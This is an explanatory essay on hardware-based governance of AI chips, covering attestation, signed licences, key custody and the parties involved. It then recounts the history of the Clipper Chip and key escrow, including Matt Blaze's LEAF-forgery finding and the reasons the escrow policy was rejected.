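# The Clipper Chip, Trusted Computing and the Acceptance of On-Chip AI Governance

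## How chips can enforce rules, and who holds the keys

Proposals for on-chip AI governance would build functions into AI chips, their firmware or their attached hardware to help someone other than the owner verify or enforce rules about the chip. Such a function might report roughly where a chip is, reliably count the computing it has done, or stop it from running without a current permission. The term "on-chip governance mechanisms" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The report proposed them mainly for the specialised chips in data centres, to help enforce US export controls in the near term and to verify international agreements on AI later. Smuggling has made enforcing export controls more pressing. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022,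 and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025.

Two earlier attempts to build control into hardware met strong resistance. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip whose keys officials could obtain to listen in. From around 2000 the computer industry developed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can report what software a computer is running. China later responded to the TPM by developing its own national standards.

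Critics of using AI chips to enforce rules cite the Clipper Chip as a precedent, while advocates treat it as a lesson in design. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, presents it as proof that built-in government access weakens security and drives customers away. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, uses the comparison to criticize a more recent bill in Congress, and CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, has used it to criticize American plans to track chips. Among advocates, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect the public to distrust anything that resembles Clipper, and conclude that new mechanisms may fail in the same way without strong protections against government abuse. Whether a given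 chip really resembles Clipper depends on what it can prove, what it can be made to do, and for whom.

### How a chip proves what it is

Suppose a company wants to run a confidential AI model on a rented NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre chip, in a cloud provider's building. Before sending the model, the company's server requests proof that the chip is a genuine H100 running the proper firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The chip's reply must pass through machines the cloud provider controls, where a dishonest administrator could alter it or make one up. Two mathematical tools deal with this problem.

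A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. The string, or hash, works as a fingerprint of the file, so comparing two short strings is enough to check that a chip has loaded the right firmware.

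A public-key signature shows who produced a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a mathematically linked public key. For a message m with hash H(m), the signer computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, H(m), s), which returns yes or no. Changing the message changes H(m), so the check fails. Deriving the private key from the public key is infeasible, so a valid signature is good evidence that the holder of the private key produced the signature.

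The chip therefore needs a private key that nobody can copy. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) uses patents, scattered documentation and original experiments to work out how the H100 protects its key. The factory burns a unique identity key into fuses in the silicon, and NVIDIA's patents describe one security processor on the chip as the only component with access to it. NVIDIA describes its newer Blackwell chips similarly, saying that software, firmware and the host computer cannot access the key. An outsider cannot tell from a key alone whether a chip is genuine, so NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a real NVIDIA chip.

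Signatures protect the firmware too. When the H100 starts, a small program in permanent memory runs first, and each stage then checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before launching it. The chip therefore already enforces a rule on its owner by running only firmware that NVIDIA has approved.

The protected key and the fixed start-up program together form the root of trust, the part of the device on which all its other security claims depend. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a reference document from the body that develops internet standards. It uses the term for components that someone outside has to vouch for, because the device produces no evidence about them. There is always such a component, because each stage measures the next one before starting it, and no earlier stage exists to measure the first.

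With these pieces in place, the company's server can question the chip. (In NVIDIA's scheme the checking program runs in a virtual machine that the main processor shields from the cloud provider.) The exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The server sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use. The chip has to include it in the signed answer, so nobody can replay an old answer from a time when the chip was in good order.
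2. The server collects a chain of five certificates, running from the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, in case someone has corrupted the driver that supplied the chain, and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
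4. The server fetches NVIDIA's list of correct values for that firmware and driver, checks the signature on the list, and compares the hashes. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.
5. If everything matches, the company can switch the chip to its ready state and send the model.

This is remote attestation, in which hardware sends a distant party a signed statement identifying the device and the software it is running. A matching hash shows that the firmware is the version NVIDIA listed, but not whether that version has flaws. The H100's report also does not cover what the customer computes or which country the chip is in. Attesting to such facts first requires a trustworthy way to measure them, because a false measurement can still carry a valid signature.

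### When the owner is the attacker

All this depends on the private key staying in the chip. NVIDIA's scheme guards against a cloud administrator who tampers with software or taps the connection between processor and GPU, but Gu and colleagues note that it does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside. That level of protection is reasonable for a company renting from a reputable cloud provider, but much less adequate for governance. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hardware security has mostly protected users from thieves, whereas a mechanism that enforces rules has to treat the user as a possible attacker, with physical possession of the chip and plenty of time. Someone who extracted a single identity key could use it anywhere to sign false reports that appear to come from that chip.

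The same paper grades defences against tampering. A tamper-proof chip withstands any attack within the means of the relevant attackers, while a tamper-resistant one makes attacks too expensive for some of them. Tamper-evident hardware doesn't prevent an attack but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the enclosure. CNAS thinks tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. The right grade therefore depends partly on diplomacy, because chips sold to a buyer who refuses inspections must be much harder to tamper with.

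### Orders from outside

Enforcement uses the same mathematics as attestation, in which a chip signs the facts it reports, but here the chip checks signatures on the instructions it receives. The designer stores a public key in the chip's permanent memory, and the chip carries out only instructions signed with the matching private key. An operating licence, for example, is a signed permission to keep running, and the chip slows down or stops when the permission expires.

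Whoever holds the private key that signs the licences then has the real authority. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, makes this point and treats custody of the key as a basic assumption of the design rather than a detail to settle later. The possible holders it lists are a regulator, an escrow agent (a third party that keeps the key on others' behalf), and a group of stakeholders with a threshold rule, under which a minimum number of them must act together to sign anything.

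### The parties

Eight parties have a stake in such a scheme, and their interests differ.

| Party | In the H100 example | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | NVIDIA | Selling worldwide and keeping its designs secret |
| Manufacturer | TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the chips | Orders, and a production line that nobody has compromised |
| Owner | The cloud provider | Hardware that runs without interruption or outside interference |
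| User | The company renting the chip | Keeping its model and data secret, including from the owner |
| Key holder | NVIDIA | Protecting the keys, and the power that comes with them |
| Verifier | The company's checking program | A true answer about the chip |
| Home government | The United States, which has legal power over the designer | Enforcing its own laws, such as export controls |
| Foreign government | Any other state where the chips run | Assurance that no other state can watch or stop its computers |

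One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the example, NVIDIA designs the chip, certifies its identity, signs its firmware, publishes the correct hashes and runs the revocation service. Even after checking the cryptography, the company still has to trust NVIDIA. That may be reasonable for a customer who already buys NVIDIA's products. A foreign government has more reason to worry, because the US government might compel NVIDIA to use its keys. A chip designer can also face opposing pressure from two governments at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes Chinese regulators summoning NVIDIA over suspected tracking functions while American legislators were proposing to require such functions.

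Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many cases the owner or user of a device must not be able to extract or alter its attestation keys, because they could then forge the evidence. Much of the resistance to the TPM began with this limit on owners' control over their own property.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Two schemes can use nearly identical hardware and still affect these parties very differently, depending on who holds the keys, who can inspect the design, who can switch the mechanism off, and whom the rule binds.

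The mathematics doesn't require the chip's designer to hold the keys. Birkholz and colleagues describe owners who run their own service to certify only the machines they own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes pairing each AI chip with a separate processor that checks rules, leaves open who sets those rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. The same circuit could enforce a company's internal safety rules or a treaty, or it could give a single foreign state control over how the chip is used if that state held the key.

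Inspection matters because a promise about a closed design is hard to check. In the system that Gu and colleagues studied, only NVIDIA's kernel driver was open source. NVIDIA's patents and a technical presentation gave conflicting accounts of which processor produces the attestation report, and the researchers could not resolve the conflict. They also scanned the H100's control registers, the memory locations through which software configures the chip. With the protections on, 1,042 of roughly 4.2 million readings still returned values, and no public document explains what those registers do. They may well be harmless, but a foreign government that suspected a hidden function could not rule one out from this evidence. Publishing the design of the governance mechanism would help, though chip firms have reason to fear that it would also help people copy their designs or defeat their defences.

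On the H100, protected mode is optional. If the owner leaves it off, the attestation fails and the customer can go elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that advocates of location checks argue that such functions are ordinary and already exist in iPhones. NVIDIA rejects a similar comparison between kill switches and phone features such as remote wipe, arguing that the phone's user controls those features, whereas a hardwired kill switch would be a "permanent flaw beyond user control". This is a real distinction, but a smuggler who can turn off a location check will do so. A function that the owner can disable is of little use for enforcement unless disabling it has consequences, such as an investigation or the loss of future supplies.

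Attestation often serves the people who run the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements, calls for it on AI chips so that those who supply sensitive data can check a chip before sending anything. Operators choose to bind themselves by adopting the standard, whereas an export rule binds buyers in other countries who had no part in making it. An export rule may also affect users it isn't aimed at. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that American and allied hospitals, companies and armed forces would use the same chips and share any weakness in the mechanism.

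### Backdoors, kill switches and reports

Public debate often conflates functions that give outsiders different powers. Disclosed access is a documented way for an authorised outsider to read a device's data, as in the Clipper Chip. A hidden backdoor gives similar access without the owner's knowledge. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the device remotely, but need not reveal any data. An operating licence can disable the chip without any command, because the chip stops if nobody renews the licence. A reporting function sends out particular facts, such as an approximate location, and by itself doesn't let anyone read or interrupt the user's work.

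The word "backdoor" causes the most confusion. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The text defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access and concludes that a transparent check under the owner's control cannot be one, but it also calls the Clipper Chip's access function a backdoor, although the government had publicly announced it. Critics use the word more broadly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy applies it to licences and similar controls because attackers might exploit them, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes on-chip monitoring of computations as at least a government-mandated vulnerability and at worst a backdoor for surveillance.

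The broad usage mixes worries about what a function lets its authorised holder do with worries about what a thief could do with it. Any added code carries some risk of misuse by a thief. What the authorised holder can do varies enormously, and a location report lets its recipient do far less than a decryption key would.

These categories are also not entirely fixed, because a chip accepts any firmware with the right signature. Whoever signs the firmware may be able to turn a reporting function into a kill switch by sending an update, if the hardware allows it. CNAS counts this flexibility as an advantage because regulators could implement a new export rule through a software update. A foreign buyer has reason to see it as a disadvantage, and to care more about who can sign the next version than about what the current one does.

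## How the Clipper Chip worked and where its design failed

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls and plugged in between a phone's handset and base. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's civilian cipher, and officials worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. As Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs the government's own ciphers, hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to the resulting Clipper Chip and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

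The government announced the chip in April 1993 and adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency for technical standards, published it as the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), also known as FIPS 185. The voluntary standard covered sensitive but unclassified phone calls, faxes and modem traffic. It relied on key escrow, which means storing copies of encryption keys with third parties so that an authorised body can decrypt the traffic. According to Blaze's *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (1994), NSA staff explained the motive to researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA staff did not expect criminals to choose escrowed encryption, but they did not want to release a strong system that criminals could easily turn against the government.

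### One encrypted call

Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, give the fullest public account of the scheme. Both had a part in it: Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, reviewed it for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. A call between two people with the AT&T device went like this:

1. A caller pressed a button. The two devices exchanged public values, and from these each computed the same secret 80-bit session key, which an eavesdropper could not feasibly work out.
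2. Each device passed the session key to its Clipper chip. The chip produced a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, a block of data containing an encrypted copy of the session key. The device sent the LEAF to the other phone along with a starting value for the cipher.
3. Each chip checked the LEAF it received, and would not decrypt anything until it had accepted one.
4. The devices turned speech into digital data, and the chips encrypted it in both directions with the session key, using a cipher called Skipjack.

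The NSA designed Skipjack, which encrypts data in 64-bit blocks over 32 rounds. Its 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, so an attacker trying every key would face about 17 million (2^24) times as many keys.

Every chip also held two permanent keys, which technicians loaded once, after manufacture. The unit key was different in each chip, while all chips that could talk to each other shared the same family key. Neither of them encrypted the conversation. They protected the copy of the session key, in two layers:

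LEAF = Encrypt(family key, [unit number, Encrypt(unit key, session key), checksum])

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit number | 32 bits | Identifies the chip that produced the LEAF |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Gives anyone with that unit key access to the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Allows the receiving chip to detect a false or altered LEAF |

The escrow system stored unit keys, not session keys, and split each one in two using the exclusive-or operation (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For a unit key U, the system picked a random string A of the same length and computed B = U XOR A. Anyone with both components can recover the key, because A XOR B = U, but one component alone reveals nothing about the key, since every possible U remains equally likely. The two escrow agents, NIST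 and a division of the Treasury Department, each held one component.

### What officials would do with a warrant

A law enforcement agency with a court order would first have the phone company route the suspect's line to a monitoring site. There, a special computer called the decrypt processor would use the family key to decrypt the outer layer of the LEAF and display the unit number. The agency would send that number to both escrow agents, certify its legal authority for the wiretap, and state when that authority expired. Officers from each escrow agent would then bring their key components to the site on floppy disks. The processor would combine the components into the unit key, use that to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call. One unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation, as well as any calls the agency had recorded while waiting for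 the key. The designers planned an automated version that would take no more than two hours.

The unit key never changed, so it could decrypt every call the chip ever encrypted, including calls made after the warrant expired. Only procedural rules set a time limit on the key's use. The agency had to erase the key when the surveillance ended and send confirmation to the escrow agents, and the Justice Department would investigate if none arrived.

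The agents also checked each request less thoroughly than the word "escrow" suggests. Blaze noted that officials at the Bell Labs meeting explained that the agents would not ask to see the court order. They would accept a form from the agency, backed by confirmation from the prosecutor's office, and would not verify that the requested key belonged to the person named in the order. Splitting the key stopped either agent from decrypting calls alone, but neither could notice a request for the wrong person's key.

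### A secret cipher in a sealed chip

According to Denning and Smid, Skipjack was classified because if the NSA had published it, anyone could have written a program that used the cipher without the LEAF. They add that someone who also knew the family key and the method for creating LEAFs could build phones that worked with genuine ones but blocked government access. These secrets therefore had to stay inside hardware that resisted reverse engineering.

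Clipper's cryptography made this requirement stricter. A chip that checks a public-key signature needs only the public key, which is not secret. Clipper protected the LEAF with symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, so every chip able to check a LEAF contained the secrets needed to forge one. Extracting the keys from a single chip could have exposed the family key for all of them. NSA staff told the Bell Labs group that the chip's protection could be broken, but only with the resources of a national laboratory, and that anyone with that much money could design an equally strong cipher. An ordinary foundry could make the chips without learning all of Skipjack, because technicians installed part of it later, in a secure vault.

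Outsiders could check little of the design. The published standard refers to classified documents for both Skipjack and the LEAF method, and the NSA would show them only to organisations with security clearance and a signed agreement. Buyers could observe the chip's inputs and outputs, but they could not tell whether the cipher had a deliberate weakness or how the chip computed its checksum.

To answer the first of these doubts, the government invited outside experts to examine Skipjack and report publicly, and five accepted. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher, either by trying every key or by a shortcut. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing halves every 18 months. Each extra bit of key doubles the number of keys to try, which cancels out one halving. Skipjack's key was 24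 bits longer than that of DES, so trying every key would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to become as cheap as it then was for DES. The reviewers also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy, which served only to protect wiretapping and the NSA's design techniques.

The five reviewers acknowledged that they had little time. They met twice, for three days each in June and July 1993, and worked individually in between, whereas dozens of NSA evaluators had attacked the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The reviewers could not do an independent evaluation on that scale, so they concentrated on the NSA's own design and evaluation process and ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer. One of them was also working on AT&T's Clipper phone at the time. Most importantly, their report covered only the cipher. They left the LEAF, the chips and the escrow arrangements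 for a later report because parts of the system were still being designed.

Later evidence about the cipher itself supports them. The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) explains that companies could then make software and smartcards compatible with the department's own encryption cards. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues wrote a note of first observations the day after the release, according to their *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998). *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) showed how to recover keys faster than by trying them all if the cipher ran for 31 rounds instead of 32. The attack does not break the full cipher, but one round is a thin margin, and nobody without classified access could have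 known about it when the government was asking the public to buy the chip.

### Blaze's experiment

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at Bell Labs, found the serious flaw, which was in the LEAF. Soon after NSA staff visited the lab, the agency invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of a newer device to take home, a prototype computer card code-named Tessera. The card contained Capstone, a more advanced chip with all of Clipper's functions, and its open programming interface let Blaze send data straight to the chip and read the results. The NSA agreed that he could publish what he found.

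Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, examined what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a working LEAF. He fed the card false LEAFs to see which ones it accepted, without opening the chip or attacking the cipher. The card rejected both a LEAF with a single bit changed and a genuine LEAF from an earlier session. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was real. It could only check whether the checksum fitted the current session.

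A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. When a chip decrypts a random 128-bit string with the family key, the result is effectively random too, so the checksum will be right about once in 65,536 tries. A forger can therefore test random strings on his own card until it accepts one, then send that string in place of the LEAF, without knowing the family key or the checksum formula. Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds per try, so finding a string would take about 42 minutes on average (65,536 × 0.038 seconds). Sixty cards working in parallel would take less than 45 seconds.

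He built a file-encryption program that did this, and apart from the delay it worked just like the approved version. An official who opened one of its LEAFs would see a valid checksum but a meaningless unit number and key.

The forgery mattered because one person could do it alone, while communicating with ordinary users who had changed nothing. Sidney Markowitz pointed out in the RISKS Digest (1994), an online forum on computer failures, that wide adoption of Clipper could therefore make wiretapping harder, since it would give an evader more people to talk to in secret without prior arrangement. Two people who both wanted to evade wiretaps didn't need the forgery, because they could use another cipher. Blaze also showed that they could keep Skipjack and send no LEAF, by having the receiver's chip generate one and feed it back to itself.

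Live phone calls were much less exposed to forgery. Few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection, and a forger cannot start early because the session key is new for each call. A. Padgett Peterson argued in the same forum that both phones send a LEAF, so a wiretapper can use one if the other is forged. This fits Denning and Smid's description, in which the two LEAFs contain the same session key. Using the other phone's LEAF would have been awkward, though, because officials would have needed the unit key for the phone of each person the suspect spoke to. An encrypted file or e-mail has only the sender's LEAF, so officials had no other LEAF to use if it was forged.

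Blaze's methods defeated the government's access to encrypted messages. He stressed that they did not help an attacker read encrypted traffic or tamper with signed messages.

### The official replies

A copy of Blaze's draft reached the *New York Times*, which put the story on its front page. Denning told the paper that the flaw did not undermine Clipper, though it was good to know about the vulnerabilities (Markoff, 1994, *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*). She and Smid later argued that the attack was impractical on AT&T's phone, which had no external interface for testing LEAFs and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. Production versions of the card could count faulty LEAFs and lock up after too many.

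NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued the day the story ran, maintains that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could nullify the access feature with enough time and trouble, and that anyone wanting to evade wiretaps would choose something simpler. A technical fact sheet from NIST (1994) explains why the checksum was so short. Communications engineers had opposed any checksum, because errors on a noisy line could then block a call. They accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the unit number 32, which left 16 for the checksum.

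An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch, in *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), that the finding applied only to proposed extensions of the existing standard for voice, fax and low-speed data, not to the standard itself. He said users could access the LEAF on the card but not on the phone.

AT&T was right about the practical risk to phone calls, but the weakness was in the shared design. The phone's LEAF had the same 16-bit checksum, but a closed interface and a time limit kept users from exploiting it. The spokesman also acknowledged that the Clipper Chip itself had not been tested this way.

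NIST's argument about simpler alternatives is harder to accept. It holds if escrow was meant to catch careless criminals, and the FBI's representative at Bell Labs did expect to catch roughly "only the stupid criminals". But the NSA had said it aimed to keep a strong government cipher out of criminals' hands, and a forger could use that cipher to communicate with every ordinary user. Paul Kocher made much the same complaint in the RISKS Digest and added that classification kept the public from looking for other problems. Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* later described further attacks on the Clipper design.

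The short checksum was also avoidable. Blaze suggested putting only 64 bits of the encrypted session key in the LEAF and letting the wiretapper find the other 16 by trial and error, which would take a few seconds. That would have freed enough space for a 32-bit checksum, and a forgery would then have taken about five years at his card's speed. The lock-up counter also had a drawback, since an enemy could disable a user's card by injecting noise into the line.

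### The store of keys

Forged LEAFs were a problem for the police, but the escrowed keys put people who used the system as intended at risk. Anyone who obtained the family key and both agents' components could decrypt any Clipper traffic they intercepted, past or future, and every chip sold made the collection of keys more valuable. Looking back, Blaze called the growing database "a very attractive target". He had demonstrated the forgery by experiment, while the danger to the key store is inferred from its structure.

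The government took that danger seriously. Denning and Smid describe safes that took two people to open, tamper-evident packaging for the disks, audit logs, and an extra layer of encryption on each component that neither agent could remove alone. They say they did not assess how well these safeguards would work. Each agent kept four copies of its components, divided between two sites, to guard against loss, but this also gave a thief more places to try.

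Splitting the keys protected them in storage, but not when they were generated. The published standard required an escrow agent to generate each component independently. In the system that Denning and Smid describe, however, each agent contributed only a random seed, and a single workstation in a secure room generated the complete unit keys and derived both components from them. Someone who had compromised that workstation could have copied whole batches of keys without access to either agent's safes. NSA staff told the Bell Labs group that Capstone chips, though not Clipper chips, could receive the two components in separate facilities, a safer arrangement.

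A longer checksum would have stopped Blaze's forgery, but it would not have protected the database of escrowed keys. It might even have increased the harm from a theft of those keys. A forged LEAF contains no real session key, so a theft would have endangered users who followed the rules but not those who sent forgeries. Blaze later concluded that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sound LEAF, partly because of the database and partly because Clipper required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

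## Why key escrow was rejected in the United States and abroad

The US government kept promoting key escrow for about three years after Blaze published his findings, so the flaw in the LEAF cannot fully explain why the policy failed. Civil liberties groups, software companies and foreign governments also opposed escrow, mostly for reasons that a longer checksum would not have addressed.

### The government's case

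The Clinton administration saw three ways to respond to the spread of encryption, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered. It could do nothing and risk losing court-ordered wiretaps. It could promote weak encryption, which would keep wiretaps working but leave businesses and individuals exposed to thieves and foreign spies. Or it could offer the public strong encryption and put the keys in escrow. In a 2021 interview for Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel during the dispute, recalled Vice President Al Gore calling escrow an elegant answer to a problem that otherwise required unsatisfying compromises.

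The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) set out the plan. Officials would gain no new legal powers to listen in, and the government would not hide that law enforcement could obtain the escrowed keys. Manufacturers and customers could decide whether to use the chip. To get the market started, the Attorney General would buy several thousand devices. The administration hoped a good escrowed product would reduce demand for encryption the police could not read.

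Key escrow was a reasonable bargain for anyone who trusted the government with the keys, because Skipjack was much stronger than DES. But unless many people accepted it, the police would gain little, and the government would be tempted to make escrow compulsory.

### What the public objected to

NIST proposed the standard in July 1993 and received 320 comments, 276 of them from individuals, 22 from industry organisations and 22 from government organisations. NIST acknowledged in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard.

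| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system not yet announced | 19 | 213 |
| No guarantee that other encryption would stay legal | 5 | 200 |
| Possible infringement of individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| Secret algorithm | 15 | 193 |
| Standard premature before wider policy decisions | 8 | 181 |
| Harm to US companies in foreign markets | 8 | 28 |
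| Cost of the escrow database or equipment | 2 | 9 |

These counts partly measure one group's campaign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from outside government, and over 80% of the 298 comments repeated points the EFF had made. A survey of 1,000 Americans reported in Time (1994) gives a better idea of wider opinion. Two-thirds put the privacy of phone calls ahead of preserving police wiretaps. When told about the Clipper Chip, 80% opposed it, though their answers may have depended on how interviewers described it.

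In January 1994, more than three dozen cryptographers, security specialists and privacy advocates also urged President Clinton to abandon the Clipper plan, in a letter coordinated by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR, 1994).

Much of the civil liberties argument concerned whether escrow would stay voluntary. On the day of the announcement, EFF (1993) complained that the administration had settled a central question before consulting anyone. The White House's list of questions and answers raised the possibility of legal limits on other encryption but left the matter to a later policy review. By February 1994 the administration had promised not to propose such limits, and NIST attributed many of the hostile comments to misunderstanding or scepticism on this point. The sceptics had some grounds, since a classified 1992 FBI report quoted by Jarvis and Martin recommended prohibiting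 encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time.

Opponents also doubted that encryption was hindering the police. CPSR obtained FBI documents that, by its account, showed no sign of new technology hampering investigations. In *Toward a National Encryption Strategy*, a student paper at the National War College, Camilletti (1998) reports that the FBI's director gave Congress four examples of cases obstructed by encryption, and that all four proved false. NIST, however, said the police had met very little encryption because it had been expensive and difficult to use, and it expected cheaper products to change that. The lack of past cases is therefore weak evidence against the government's forecast, although it made the problem look less urgent.

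Companies and individuals often objected to the secrecy of Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm. NIST replied that Skipjack had no trapdoors and that escrow depended on keeping the algorithm classified. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, said in remarks archived by Elon University that nobody could trust "secret mechanisms designed by an organization most of whose budget goes to spying".

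The secrecy might not have lasted anyway. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse-engineer the chip.

Seven of the 22 government organisations also complained about missing details, which made the complaint harder to dismiss as the work of campaigners. When NIST asked for comments, the government had not yet named the escrow agents or explained how they would release keys. NIST answered that these matters lay outside a technical standard and that public comment on them was unnecessary. This may have been correct as administrative law, but it meant the government never asked the public about the part of the scheme that people most needed to trust.

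### Cost and sales

Few commenters mentioned cost, but the estimated cost was high for the number of phones sold. NIST expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. In February 1994 CPSR cited an expectation of 70,000 Clipper purchases that year. The National Research Council found that by early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its encrypting phone devices, including models without the chip. Even if all of them had contained it, running the escrow system would have cost more than $1,000 per phone per year at NIST's estimate, although other escrowed devices would have shared that cost.

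AT&T sold four models of encrypting phone. The one that relied on Clipper alone went mainly to government customers. Two others used only AT&T's own algorithms, so private customers could buy encryption from the company without escrow. Total sales were low, however, which suggests that few people wanted an expensive encrypting phone of any kind. The sales figures show that Clipper failed to become the usual choice, but not how many buyers rejected it because of escrow.

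### From Clipper to key recovery

The administration had begun looking for alternatives before Clipper's poor sales became clear. When it approved the standard in February 1994, the White House (1994) also promised to work with industry on other escrow products. In July, the month after Blaze's findings became public, Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell about a change of course. An EFF announcement that Weaver (1994) forwarded in *Clipper news* described the letter as a retreat from the chip. The government continued to pursue escrow, however. Edwards (1995) describes a workshop to help draft a federal standard for escrow in software, which would not have needed a special chip.

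In July 1996 the White House announced a version of key escrow called key recovery. As Jarvis and Martin recount, trusted private companies would hold the keys instead of federal agencies, and customers could use the same system to recover keys they had lost. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, later described this as a change in marketing. Key recovery met a business need for stored data much better than it did for live communications. A company may well want a spare key to files that an employee has encrypted, but once a phone call is over, its participants have no use for the key, while a wiretapper who recorded the call does.

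The government could use export rules to press companies to cooperate. Exported encryption products could generally use keys of only 40 bits. In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building and marketing products with key recovery. The offer was valuable because a 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. Licences would last six months at a time, and companies that made too little progress could lose them. After the two years, anything stronger than 40 bits would need key recovery to qualify for export.

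These rules also affected Americans, because many manufacturers avoided the expense of making two versions and sold the weaker one everywhere. The government could therefore influence what Americans bought without asking Congress to restrict domestic encryption.

Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery. It grew to more than fifty members, but their commitment is doubtful. Jim Bidzos, whose cryptography company RSA was a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members had wanted to help, while others just hadn't wanted to refuse the government outright.

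### Two expert reports

The National Research Council's study came out in May 1996, before the export offer. Thirteen of the 16 committee members held security clearances, and those 13 concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without the classified details. This undercut any claim that critics would agree with the government if they knew what it knew. The council found that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, that its spread was inevitable in the long run, and that existing policy discouraged a tool the country needed. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls gradually without abolishing them.

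The National Research Council committee recommended that the government explore escrowed encryption for its own uses, to learn how it might operate. The committee also corrected critics who equated escrow with weak encryption, pointing out that an escrowed cipher can be very strong against anyone without authorised access.

In May 1997 Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson, Blaze, Diffie and several other specialists published the second, more hostile report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. According to Jarvis and Martin, it concluded that such systems would substantially weaken security and greatly increase costs for users, and that building the necessary infrastructure was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group with industry funding, coordinated the work.

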